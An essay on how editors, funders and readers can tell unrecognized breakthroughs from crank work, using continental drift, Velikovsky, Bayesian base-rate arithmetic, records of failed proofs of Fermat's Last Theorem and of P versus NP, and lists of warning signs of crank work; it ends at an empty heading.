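# Telling unrecognized breakthroughs from crank work when the judges lack the framework

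## The judge's problem and the arithmetic of screening

Every field of research attracts heterodox claims, which contradict what its specialists accept. Most are wrong. A few are right, and some of these look wrong even to competent specialists because they lack the framework (the concepts, methods and standards) needed to follow the claims. Crank work is heterodox work that is wrong and whose author does not respond to correction, whatever the author's credentials.

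Editors, funders, referees and ordinary readers regularly have to decide what to do with heterodox claims whose framework they lack. Philosophers of science have long argued over the related "demarcation problem" of separating science from pseudoscience. The judge has the narrower problem of deciding whether a single claim is right, whatever sort of activity produced it.

### Continental drift and *Worlds in Collision*

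In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. He was trying to reconcile two findings that seemed incompatible, as the historian of science Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. Matching fossils showed that continents now far apart had once been connected. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so the lost land that geologists imagined between them could not simply have sunk. If the continents had moved apart, both findings could be true. Wegener's idea also explained why traces of an ice age that peaked some 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including hot deserts. On his map, those traces were grouped around the South Pole, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

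American geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, reprints long passages they wrote for a 1928 symposium volume. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago listed eighteen objections in five pages and repeated a remark he had heard at a meeting, that believing Wegener meant throwing out seventy years of geology and starting again. Bailey Willis thought Wegener's book read like the work of an advocate. In the 1960s, surveys of the sea floor found parallel stripes of rock with alternating magnetic polarity, as expected if new sea floor forms and spreads while the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. By the early 1970s, plate tectonics, which incorporated continental drift, was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

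In 1950 the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, which argued that similar myths among ancient peoples all recorded one real catastrophe. As Gordin (2017) recounts in *The problem with pseudoscience*, Velikovsky claimed that around 1500 BCE a comet swept close to the Earth, tilted its axis, rained down fire and finally settled into orbit as the planet Venus. The book became a bestseller. Astronomers reviewed it with hostility, and some proposed a boycott of its publisher, Macmillan, which passed the title to a competitor within weeks. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, quotes a letter to Macmillan from the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley, who called the hypothesis "the most arrant nonsense of my experience". Velikovsky's followers saw him as a second Galileo, but he was never vindicated. Gradowski also quotes a 1980 comparison, which noted that nearly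 all earth scientists had come to accept that continents move in less than a decade, while eighteen years of spacecraft studies of Venus had not helped Velikovsky's case.

### Where Wegener's critics were right

The specialists in the first story had a sound objection. Wegener proposed that two forces moved his continents: a "pole-fleeing" force, a by-product of the Earth's rotation that pushes raised land toward the equator, and a westward drag from the tides. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, argued that both were far too weak. According to the Linda Hall Library, he gave drift a single paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 book and called it "impossible", because a small force cannot push a continent across a resisting sea floor. He was right about those forces. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) accepts his argument that a mass of solid rock could not plow through the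 ocean floor without breaking up, and Krill reports that modern geologists also side with Jeffreys on the forces.

Wegener made other mistakes. He dated the opening of the North Atlantic to the most recent geological period, based on a survey of specialists' opinions about when supposed land bridges had disappeared. This made his estimate of the speed of drift far too high. He also kept defending his two forces long after others had shown that they were inadequate.

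The critics went wrong when they moved from "these forces cannot move continents" to "continents do not move". USGS calls the missing force a fatal weakness of the theory, but Oreskes disagrees that it explains the rejection. Geologists debated possible causes energetically in the 1920s, and the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed the one now accepted, that radioactive heat stirs slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and these currents carry the continents along. Oreskes traces the American hostility to older commitments. American geologists held that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses side by side, and Wegener seemed to have chosen his before weighing the others. Drift also contradicted their model of how the crust floats, which predicted gravity measurements across the United States very precisely, and it threatened to undermine their practice of interpreting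 the past by analogy with the present.

The dates are partly consistent with both accounts. Holmes didn't publish his full paper until 1931, so a geologist who doubted drift in 1924 because it lacked a cause was being reasonable. But Charles Schuchert, a leading opponent and an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, had heard about the mantle currents from Holmes by letter in 1927 and declined to ask him for the paper. *American Intransigence* (2007) goes further and disputes that the symposium papers were strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift. That seems right, because Jeffreys's argument ruled out one mechanism but left open whether the continents had moved.

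### Why right and wrong look alike from outside

A reader in 1950 who knew little geology and less astronomy would have found Wegener's and Velikovsky's books similar in several ways. Both men had trained in other fields. Each began with a resemblance, between coastlines for Wegener and between myths for Velikovsky, and then searched the literature of several disciplines for support. Each promised a single explanation for things that specialists explained separately. Neither could name a physical cause that physicists would accept, and specialists scorned both.

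Unrecognized breakthroughs resemble crank work because a judge without the framework can measure how far a claim is from accepted belief, and a correct claim that overturns that belief is as far from it as a wrong one. Gradowski lists seven norms that fringe theories tend to break, including three that Wegener broke: a theory should agree with established results, someone should understand its mechanism at least in principle, and its author should have training in the discipline. Nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied came from outsiders, but because this finding covers only successes, it cannot show how outsiders fare in general (survivorship bias).

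The outward signs of scholarship don't help judges much either. In the 1960s and 1970s Velikovsky's admirers set up college courses and then journals, with referees, footnotes and complicated orbital calculations. Gordin points out that every new discipline has to build the same things. He is equally doubtful about the best-known test of whether a theory is scientific, Karl Popper's requirement that it be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. Bigfoot enthusiasts make falsifiable predictions, while cosmologists and geologists often study past events that nobody can repeat. A falsifiable theory can also be false. Relativity and cold fusion both met intense skepticism from specialists, and the existence of a controversy did not indicate how it would end.

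### Incommensurability, and how much rivals still share

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, gave the best-known account of why able scientists can fail to understand one another. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that rival frameworks are "incommensurable", a term from mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no common unit measures both exactly. In science, the two sides may use the same words for different things, disagree about which problems matter, and judge solutions differently, and they have no neutral standard to settle the dispute. An argument that is decisive in one framework may therefore count for little in the other, even if nobody has made a logical error.

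When continental drift was being debated, geologists routinely inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, assuming that the animals had lived in climates like those of their modern counterparts. If continents move, the arrangement of land and sea changes too, and Oreskes notes that a continent in the tropics need not have had tropical animals. So a standard method seemed to count against drift, but if drift was true, the method had limits. Schuchert, an opponent of drift, agreed that Africa and South America shared some striking species and rock formations. But he reckoned that under Wegener's hypothesis many marine faunas should have between 50 and 75 percent of their species in common, and he found about 5 percent. Supporters of drift looked at much the same record and thought the similarities overwhelming.

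Critics of Kuhn reply, with good reason, that rivals usually share many observations and quite a few standards. Everyone in the drift debate agreed that moving ice scratches boulders and that ice sheets do not normally spread across tropical lowlands. Wegener relied on this agreement in his paper for the 1928 volume, where he pointed American geologists to deposits near Boston and in Oklahoma, Kansas and Colorado that some of them took for glacial. On his reconstruction, those places had lain within 10 to 20 degrees of the equator at the time, so his account of ancient climate was in serious trouble if the deposits really were glacial and of that age. Even geologists who found drift absurd could examine the deposits. Krill reports that later work found no glaciation of that age at any of the sites.

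Shapley also had common ground with Velikovsky. He argued that civilization would not be here if the Earth had stopped turning within historical times, and one can follow that argument without any view on how to interpret myths. Kuhn himself later listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values that scientists share across frameworks, though he insisted that they weigh them differently. Incommensurability in this milder form is a matter of degree, so the judge has some common ground to work from. Two judges with the same facts may still reach different verdicts, as Schuchert and Wegener did.

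### Who is judging, and what about

How much a judge can assess directly depends on the judge's background. A layperson knows neither the old framework nor the new one, and has to rely on outward signs and what others say. In 1950, a layperson in the United States who followed the experts would have rejected both continental drift and Velikovsky's claims, with no way of knowing which rejection was the mistake.

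An expert who learned the older framework can do much more, as Jeffreys did when he tested the proposed forces. But such an expert cannot easily tell an established fact from an assumption the field makes out of habit. Geologists trusted the American model of the floating crust because it had made successful predictions, and they kept it when drift contradicted it. That was reasonable given the evidence they had, but drift turned out to be right.

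Judging is hardest when no human yet has the framework behind the work. A new theory that only its author understands comes close to this, but the author can at least answer questions. Wegener did, and by the late 1920s Holmes, the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly and the South African geologist Alexander du Toit could too. An AI system may produce research that nobody can follow, and then the judge has no such person to ask.

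People often conflate three questions that need separate answers, which are whether a claim is correct, whether it is important, and whether anyone understands it. Wegener's central claim was correct and important, but nobody in 1912, including Wegener, understood why continents move. As late as 1929 he wrote that the problem of the forces was still in its infancy. Jeffreys's objection was correct and well understood, but it mattered less than his readers supposed. Velikovsky's story was easy to understand and would have been enormously important if true, but it was false. Correctness also has to be judged claim by claim, because a theory contains several claims. Wegener's work included the claims that the continents have moved, that tides moved them, and that the North Atlantic opened recently. Only the first was right, so a judge who accepted or rejected the whole theory would have been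 wrong about part of it.

### Two errors and Bayes' rule

A judge can accept work that is wrong (false acceptance) or reject work that is right (false rejection), and either error can lead to deaths. As an example of false rejection, Gradowski gives the nineteenth-century physicians who dismissed the idea that their unwashed hands spread childbed fever, and so allowed decades of deadly infections. For false acceptance, she cites Thabo Mbeki's South African government, which took seriously the theory that a virus does not cause AIDS. On mainstream accounts, antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives there if the government had dismissed the theory.

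A judge's error rates depend on skill, but how far anyone should trust the judge's approval depends just as much on the base rate, which is the share of such claims that are right before anyone examines them. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 heterodox claims are right, and that a fairly good judge passes 80 percent of the right claims and only 2 percent of the wrong ones. Then 8 right claims and about 200 wrong ones pass, so only about 4 percent of the approved claims are right.

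This result comes from the large number of wrong claims. People tend to find it surprising because a judge who mistakes only one wrong claim in fifty for a breakthrough sounds reliable.

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updates, gives the same answer in a form that is easy to extend:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs with right work than with wrong work. Here it is 80 divided by 2, or 40. The odds before the check were 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Multiplying these odds by 40 gives 40 to 999, a probability of 3.85 percent. A feature that is equally common in right and wrong heterodox work has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however impressive or off-putting it looks.

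If a second check passes 80 percent of right claims and 5 percent of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, then on average 6.4 of the 8 right claims survive, along with 10 of the 200 wrong ones. About 39 percent of the claims that pass both checks are right. The second check is less discriminating than the first, with a likelihood ratio of 16, but it still makes a surviving claim about ten times as likely to be right. Together, the two checks reject an average of 3.6 of the original ten right claims.

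That calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that a wrong claim that fooled the first judge is no more likely than other wrong claims to fool the second, and that right claims do not fail both checks for a shared reason. Two referees from the same school may well break this condition. Suppose the second referee has the same blind spots as the first, and passes 90 percent of the right claims that the first one passed and 80 percent of the wrong ones. The second approval then raises the probability that a claim is right only from 3.85 to 4.3 percent.

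Shared blind spots can produce false rejections in the same way, and Krill describes a case. Few geophysicists looked for a force that could move continents, because prominent geologists told them that Wegener's geological evidence was invalid. Those geologists rejected the evidence because they knew of no such force. Each discipline was relying on the other's verdict, though to an onlooker they appeared to have reached the same one independently.

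The base rate matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is also the number that nobody knows. With the two checks above, the results range widely:

| Share of claims that are right at the start | Probability right after the first check | Probability right after both independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 39% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% | 99% |

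Gradowski objects to inferring from the historical record that fringe theories have a low base rate of success. She argues that since scientists have mostly refused to investigate these theories, it is no surprise that few have succeeded. Her objection holds for claims that nobody tested, but it does little to help Velikovsky, because spacecraft investigated his subject for eighteen years. Still, a field's record of rejections partly reflects its own habits, and a judge who uses that record to estimate the base rate may let old false rejections lead to new ones.

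Overall accuracy is a bad way to score a judge when breakthroughs are this rare. The judge in the example decides 98 percent of the cases correctly, but someone who rejected every submission unread would decide 99.9 percent correctly and find no breakthroughs.

### When to rely on a claim and when to look into it

A 39 percent chance of being right may be ample or far too little, depending on what follows from a mistake. Let B be the benefit of acting on a claim that turns out right, and L the loss from acting on one that turns out wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If the claim has probability p of being right, acting on it brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Acting is worthwhile when pB is larger than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives the acceptance threshold:

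p > L / (L + B)

When the harm from a mistake equals the benefit of a success, the threshold is 50 percent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90 percent, and a claim with a 39 percent chance of being right falls short. If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold drops to about 9 percent, and the same claim clears it. The formula also accounts for false rejection, because B is what a judge gives up by rejecting a correct claim. Two people who agree on the evidence for a claim can therefore both be right to make different decisions about acting on it, if their stakes differ.

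The threshold for investigating a claim is different from the threshold for relying on it. Suppose a thorough investigation takes resources worth C and always gives the right answer. The judge acts only if the claim survives, so the loss L never arises, and investigating is worthwhile whenever pB exceeds C, or p exceeds C/B. If B is 100 units, L is 900 and C is 1, relying on the claim requires a probability above 90 percent, while investigating it requires a probability above only 1 percent.

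Investigations are fallible, which narrows the gap. Let s be the share of right claims that survive investigation and f the share of wrong ones. If the judge acts on whatever survives, the threshold for investigating becomes (C + fL) / (sB + fL). With s at 80 percent and f at one in a thousand, that is about 2.3 percent, still far below 90. With f at 5 percent, the threshold rises to 37 percent, because the judge would act on too many wrong claims. A low threshold for investigation is justified only if the investigation is strict enough for the losses at stake, or if further checks come before any action.

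Relying on all 208 claims that passed the first judge would lose about 179,000 units, since nearly 200 are wrong and each of those does 900 units of harm. Investigating all 208 with the stricter test would use 208 units and, after allowing for the test's occasional mistakes, leave a net gain of about 250. Investigating all 10,000 original claims would lose about 18,000 units, because the investigations would use 10,000, the ten or so wrong claims that slip through would do about 9,000 units of harm, and the eight right claims that survive would bring in only 800. On these figures, a crude first screen is worth having even though it discards two of the ten right claims, provided that screening a claim uses less than about a fortieth of the units needed to investigate it fully.

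Gradowski doubts that anyone can yet weigh risks and benefits this way for fringe theories in general, and she is right that the inputs are guesses. But the gap between the two thresholds remains even if the guesses are far off, and it fits her own distinction between tolerating a theory and believing it. Scientists can let others pursue an idea, or pay for a test of it, without endorsing it. In 1923 du Toit went to South America, with Carnegie Institution money that Daly had lobbied for, to test whether the rocks matched those of Africa as Wegener said they should. A funder could have paid for that trip while thinking drift quite unlikely.

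The weak point of the arithmetic is that it assumes a judge can spend months on a claim with a 4 percent chance of being true and not grow more confident in it before the results come in. Gradowski concedes that tolerance can turn into belief, and gives the Mbeki government's interest in the non-viral theories of AIDS as an example.

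## Why stories of vindicated outsiders mislead

Nobody knows how often heterodox claims turn out to be right, so people tend to rely on stories. Daniel Shechtman's research group threw him out after he reported quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Linus Pauling, the most eminent chemist of the time, joked that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Shechtman won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Few doctors took Barry Marshall seriously when he proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, so in 1984 he infected himself with it and then cured himself with antibiotics. He later won a Nobel Prize too. Anyone with a rejected theory can cite cases like these, which can make rejection seem like a good sign.

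The science writer Matt Ridley told both stories in a newspaper column and then explained what is wrong with the moral. He guessed that 90 percent of great scientists start out as heretics, but also that 90 percent of scientific heretics talk nonsense. Both can be true. Suppose that 90 of 100 great scientists began as heretics and that no other heretics were right. If 90 percent of heretics talk nonsense, there were 900 heretics in all. If there were instead 90,000, only one in a thousand was right, yet 90 percent of great scientists would still have begun as heretics. The biographies of great scientists therefore don't show how many other heretics failed.

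Ridley compares the mistake to "Meadow's Law", named after the pediatrician Roy Meadow, which holds that one sudden infant death in a family is tragic, two are suspicious and three mean murder. The law accounts for how improbable several natural deaths in one family are, but not for how improbable several murders are. Similarly, great discoverers often meet ridicule, but they are so rare that a ridiculed person is still unlikely to be one.

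A judge needs to know whether specialists ridicule right claims more often than wrong ones. Suppose they ridicule 90 percent of right unorthodox claims and 99 percent of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.91, so ridicule slightly lowers the odds that a claim is right.

The stories persuade because of survivorship bias. People draw conclusions from the successes because nobody recorded the failures. In *An Open-Letter to All Cranks*, Novella (2022) tells people who send him their theories that for every Galileo there were countless cranks whose names they have never heard. He is surely right, but we can't calculate a base rate without knowing how many cranks there were.

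The sociologist Bernard Barber published a paper on scientists' resistance to discovery in 1961, and Juan Miguel Campanario later gathered cases of rejected work that went on to win Nobel Prizes. Even careful collections like these include only work that later succeeded. They show that competent judges sometimes reject important work, but not how often rejected work turns out to be important. Suppose a collection contains 20 prizewinning discoveries that journals first turned down. The collection would be the same whether journals turned down 2,000 heterodox papers over that period, making one in a hundred a prizewinner, or 200,000, making one in ten thousand a prizewinner.

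A researcher could work out what share of Nobel-winning discoveries were first rejected, but that would not give the rate of false rejection. It would leave out correct work that never recovered from its rejection, so the true rate could well be higher.

### Where someone kept the failures

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen offered 100,000 marks, bequeathed by Paul Wolfskehl, for the first proof. The rules allowed the judges to consider only printed work, but people sent in manuscripts anyway. The judges also had to wait at least two years after publication so that other mathematicians could comment.

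Ribenboim's *The Early History of Fermat's Last Theorem* reprints a 1974 letter from F. Schlichting, the Göttingen assistant who was then answering people who sent in proofs of the theorem. The Göttingen society registered 621 solutions in the first year of its prize for a proof. Nobody counted the total, but the correspondence filled about three meters of storage. The society's secretary returned "complete nonsense" at once and passed on whatever looked like mathematics to an assistant, who read it, found the mistake and replied. In 1974, three or four such letters still arrived each month. According to Corry's *Fermat History* (2007), more than a thousand false proofs appeared in print between 1908 and 1912, and one journal, read mainly by schoolteachers, had published over 111 of them by 1911. Edmund Landau, who handled the correspondence in its early years, had a form letter printed with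 blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave the manuscripts to students, who filled in the blanks.

In 1997 Andrew Wiles, a professional number theorist, collected the Wolfskehl Prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The University of St Andrews' *27th June* puts the number of attempts in the thousands. This fits a rough estimate, since three or four letters a month from 1909 to 1996, plus the first year's 621, come to between 3,800 and 4,900. Counting Wiles's proof, about one attempt in 4,000 was right.

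This is about the best evidence available, but it has several gaps. Corry thinks nobody can estimate how many unpublished proofs reached mathematicians elsewhere. Some people presumably wrote more than once. The prize money also affected the number of attempts, which multiplied when the prize was announced and, according to a Göttingen-trained schoolteacher whom Corry cites, fell off as inflation destroyed the prize's value. A prize can therefore lower the base rate by attracting bad attempts, though this one also attracted good work. Arthur Wieferich received 100 marks for real progress, and the number theorist Philipp Furtwängler wrote that the new interest had prompted him to publish results he was not yet satisfied with.

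The larger limitation is that the Göttingen judges had the framework that most of the senders lacked. Schlichting reported that nearly all the solutions used little beyond high-school mathematics, so an assistant could find the faulty line, though this sometimes took effort. In Wegener's case, the judges lacked the concepts. Reliable counts of failure exist mainly where judges can follow the work, and we can only guess whether the rate is similar where they cannot.

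The Paris Academy of Sciences had faced a similar flood in the eighteenth century. Its visitors and correspondents claimed to have squared the circle, which means constructing, with ruler and compass, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. In 1775 the academicians decided to stop examining these solutions, as well as perpetual-motion machines. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, gives their reasons for barring the circle-squarers. Many people wrongly believed there was a prize for solving the problem, and long experience had convinced the academicians that criticizing the solutions did no good.

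The decision is good evidence of how the senders behaved, but it gives no figures. It also meant that the Academy would examine no later attempts, so any list of failures would have ended there. The Academy missed no correct solution for squaring the circle by refusing to look, though it could not have known this in 1775. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, which makes the construction impossible, so the base rate of success had always been zero.

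The third record concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *The P-versus-NP page* (Woeginger, 2016) lists 116 entries, nearly all of them claims to have settled the question. Sixty-one claim that P equals NP and 49 that it does not. One claims both, depending on which axioms of arithmetic the reader accepts. Three more conclude that the question is unprovable or undecidable, and two do not reach an answer. One of the 61 is an April Fool's joke, which its author asked Woeginger to point out because some readers had taken it seriously.

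Someone who knows no computer science can tell from these figures that at least 49 of the entries reach a false conclusion, because P either equals NP or it doesn't. Two of the authors argued for both answers, in different years.

Woeginger reports that experts have verified and accepted only one paper on his P versus NP page. The paper, by Mihalis Yannakakis, shows that one popular route to proving P equals NP could never work, but it does not settle the question. The question was still publicly unsettled on November 28, 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) surveyed the latest results.

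But a proof that was never accepted is not necessarily wrong. Woeginger links to a prominent complexity theorist, Oded Goldreich, explaining why he refuses to check such papers, and a correct proof could in principle be on the list unread. The list also depends on links that readers sent in, ends in 2016, and often puts several papers by one author under a single entry. Some authors withdrew their proofs when they found a flaw, so their work was wrong but not crank work by the definition used here.

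Even a complete list of this length would be too short to estimate a very small base rate. If 113 independent claims produce no successes, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 2.6 percent, so the base rate could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. As the earlier table showed, those two rates lead to very different verdicts on a claim that has passed two independent checks. The claims are also not independent, because they all concern the same problem and will all fail if existing methods cannot solve it.

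### Right work that left no record

The missing failures make heterodox claims look better than they are, but unrecognized successes have the opposite effect. If someone was right but gave up after being rejected, and nobody took up the idea again, the idea looks like another failure in every record.

Some near misses suggest how people with correct ideas could be forgotten or dismissed as cranks. About fifty years before Ignaz Semmelweis, the Aberdeen doctor Alec Gordon tried and failed to persuade his colleagues that doctors spread childbed fever. Historians have a reason to mention Gordon because the idea was eventually accepted. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper on endosymbiosis, the theory that parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria. Konstantin Mereschkowsky had argued for a similar theory decades earlier without success. If Margulis had given up after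 the rejections, both of them might now count as cranks.

In other cases a claim was vindicated only after a new instrument provided the evidence, and claims that still lack such an instrument have had no chance of being vindicated this way. As Gradowski recounts, sailors reported seas glowing to the horizon 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and scientists routinely dismissed the sightings as hallucinations. In 2005 researchers confirmed them from old satellite images. Cell biologists dismissed the Golgi body, a structure found in most complex cells, as a staining error for over half a century, until electron microscopes made it impossible to deny.

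Of Gradowski's two detailed cases, the idea that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field took longer to be vindicated. A naturalist proposed it in 1859, and the biologist August Weismann called it absurd and magical in *Nature* twenty years later. Over the following century, researchers tried to change birds' behavior with magnets, without success. Nobody knew how an animal could detect so weak a field, and by the 1950s the sun and stars seemed to explain navigation well enough. Anyone listing failed theories in 1960 would have included this one, with good experimental support. Then in 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko, a doctoral student, and his professor Friedrich Merkel published an experiment that used coils to turn magnetic north around captive robins. The birds shifted the direction of their migratory activity to match.

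A rejected truth can be found again, because others can still study the same phenomena. Gradowski cites the sociologist Robert Merton's finding that several groups often come close to the same discovery independently. Rejection may therefore delay a discovery by decades and deprive the first discoverer of credit more often than it loses the discovery for good. That should hold best in crowded fields. An idea that takes an unusual combination of skills to think of is probably more likely to be lost, since there may be no second person to think of it. Nobody has a way to count such cases, so the rate of false rejection is as uncertain as the base rate.

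### Gradowski's case for tolerance

Gradowski argues that scientists should be much more tolerant of fringe theories, by which she means, roughly, theories that a discipline's journals ignore, whether or not they are true. Tolerating a theory means at least not obstructing people who work on it. She points to cases such as drift and the birds, in which scientists derided a theory that their successors accepted only much later, and accepting it advanced the field. She concludes that ridicule delayed good research and may still be doing so.

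Her cases do show that some fringe theories succeed, and she claims no more than that about how often they do. She grants that the vast majority seem to fail, but attributes this partly to intolerance and adds that most mainstream theories eventually fail too.

The attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem are a fair test of her point about intolerance. Göttingen kept a prize open for decades, a journal gave the attempts their own section, and an assistant looked for the mistake in anything that resembled mathematics. The attempts failed because they contained errors. On Woeginger's list, at least 49 entries are wrong regardless of how they were received. So intolerance cannot be the general reason heterodox claims fail.

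Her point is stronger for the empirical sciences. A mathematical proof has to contain everything needed to check it, so one willing reader can find the flaw. A theory about continents or birds needs expeditions and experiments, and if nobody will pay for them, it may stay on the fringe whether or not it is right. Even in the empirical sciences, intolerance explains only part of the delay. Weismann's scorn can't have helped, but the researchers who put magnets on pigeons did test the idea, and their tests failed.

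Gradowski also argues that tolerance need not take more resources, since independent researchers usually pay for fringe work themselves and scientists would save the effort they spend on shaming them. That is plausible if tolerance means leaving people alone, whereas examining their work takes time. Wolfskehl's will required a yearly announcement of the prize in the main mathematical journals, but after the first few years the journals refused to print it because they were overwhelmed with letters. The case for letting people pursue unlikely ideas is much stronger than the case for having a specialist examine all of them.

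She also cites a 2023 study in *Nature*, which reported that research has become less disruptive and draws on a narrower range of past work. She takes this to suggest that intolerance has caused a decline in science. The study is weak evidence for this, because other causes would produce the same pattern. One, which she discusses herself, is that fewer large discoveries may remain to be made.

A better argument for some tolerance is that wrong claims can lead to valid results. The blog post *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) rejects the idea that such proofs will be correct but suggests they might still contain ideas for speeding up algorithms in practice. The only result on Woeginger's page that specialists accept came from refuting a wrong claim. In the 1980s Ted Swart claimed to have proved that P equals NP by rewriting a hard problem as a linear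 program, a type of problem that computers can solve quickly. Yannakakis responded with a theorem showing that any symmetric linear program for the related traveling salesman problem must be exponentially large.

### Insiders, outsiders and Miller's heretics

A base rate is useful only for people who resemble the group it came from, and the heroes of the usual stories differ from most of the people who wrote to Göttingen. Schlichting said that the senders often had a technical education and a failed career. Shechtman and Marshall were trained researchers who contradicted their own colleagues. Novella makes a related point about Galileo, who published and argued with the serious scientists of his day. Novella goes too far when he denies that the geniuses people now admire were ever rejected as cranks, because Shechtman was. But Shechtman's odds of being right don't apply to someone who writes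 to strangers about a proof that took a weekend.

Gradowski found that outsiders proposed nearly all the successful fringe theories she studied, which seems to point the other way. But most of these outsiders had some scientific training, so they resemble Shechtman more than the typical Fermat correspondent. Wegener had a degree in astronomy. Robin Baker, who worked on magnetic sense in humans, was a zoologist. Semmelweis was an assistant in obstetrics, the field he was trying to change.

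Even if outsiders make most breakthroughs, any given outsider's claim can still be unlikely to be correct. Suppose outsiders make 10,000 heterodox claims and 6 are right, while trained insiders make 100 and 4 are right. Outsiders then account for 60 percent of the breakthroughs, but an insider's claim is about 67 times as likely to be correct. These figures are invented, because nobody has counted heterodox claims by insiders. Insiders probably do have a higher success rate, since they know the standard mistakes and the obstacles that made earlier attempts fail.

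Mathematical training does not guarantee a correct proof. Lindemann, whose work on π showed that the circle cannot be squared, published four mistaken proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem between 1901 and 1909. When Gabriel Lamé presented a proof of the theorem to the Paris Academy in 1847, Joseph Liouville noticed that Lamé had assumed certain complex numbers could be split into prime factors in only one way, which is not true in general. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, relied on the same assumption before he recognized the mistake.

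The right comparison group can also change quickly. For more than 150 years, the record of failed attempts was a good reason to doubt any new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Basu and Sabin report that on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof made with the help of the AI model Claude. A judge who had dismissed it because of the earlier failures would have been wrong to do so. Those failures came from people working without such a tool, so they were a poor guide to what people could do with one.

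In an interview that Brandeis University published as *An Epistemology of Scientific Crackpottery*, the biochemist Chris Miller divides scientific outliers into four types. Con men fabricate data, and mountebanks sell promises of future wonders. The other two types sincerely hold contrarian ideas. Heretic-heroes, who turn out to be right, include Barbara McClintock, who discovered that genes can jump between places on chromosomes, and Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren. Heretic-crackpots, who turn out to be wrong, include Gilbert Ling, who denied that cells have membranes, and Peter Duesberg, who says that HIV is harmless.

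Miller's cases are better comparisons than Galileo and a stranger with a manuscript, because nearly all of his heretics were accomplished scientists. He thinks the clearest difference between the heroes and the crackpots is that heroes take in contrary evidence, while crackpots cling to their ideas despite it. Miller joined the laboratory of one of the crackpots, Ling, as a doctoral student trained in physics. He found Ling's ideas appealing, in part because he "didn't know any biology at all", and rejected them only after checking the theory against the known facts about cells.

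That suggests the types are hard to use in advance. Miller had to learn enough biology to recognize contrary evidence before he could see that Ling was ignoring it. McClintock met so much hostility that she stopped publishing on jumping genes in 1953, but she continued the work. If she had been wrong, her persistence could easily have looked like Ling's. Miller's definition of a hero also includes being right, so nobody can apply the label with confidence until the dispute is over. His examples also don't show how common either type is, because he chose a few memorable people of each.

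Survivorship bias also affects Miller's account of fraud. He says con men do little harm because others always find them out very quickly, but he can't use frauds that nobody has found out as examples.

Pauling's career shows why a base rate for people is a poor substitute for a base rate for claims. Miller calls him arguably the greatest chemist of the twentieth century but uses him to illustrate crackpottery, because he kept promoting vitamin C against colds and cancer after many trials had found no effect on colds. He was also the expert who mocked Shechtman over quasicrystals. A judge who trusted Pauling's record would have been right about much of chemistry but wrong about vitamin C and quasicrystals.

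## Warning signs that can be read without following the argument

Judges who cannot rely on an author's record can still look at the submission. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Readers had been asking him about a new preprint in which Friedland, a serious mathematician, claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Aaronson risked being remembered for missing a genius if he was too strict with such papers, and spending his life proofreading crackpots' work if he was too lenient.

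A warning sign is a feature a judge can notice without following the argument. It is useful only if it is more common in wrong work than in right work, which gives it a likelihood ratio below 1. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, assigns points to 36 such features in physics, which he had learned to spot while moderating an online physics newsgroup. The oldest well-known list comes from a 1953 talk by the chemist Irving Langmuir. His *Pathological Science* (1968) describes six symptoms of what he called "the science of things that aren't so".

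| Kind of sign | Baez | Aaronson | Langmuir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Words in capitals, "Einstien" | No TeX, long passages of textbook material | None |
| Conduct | Repeating a false statement after careful correction, alleging a conspiracy | Ignoring earlier work | Excuses made up on the spot |
| Credentials | Citing one's schooling as evidence of sanity | Left out on purpose | None |
| Content | Contradictions, no testable predictions | Proving too much, contradicting a known theorem | An effect that doesn't grow with its cause |

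### Style, conduct and credentials

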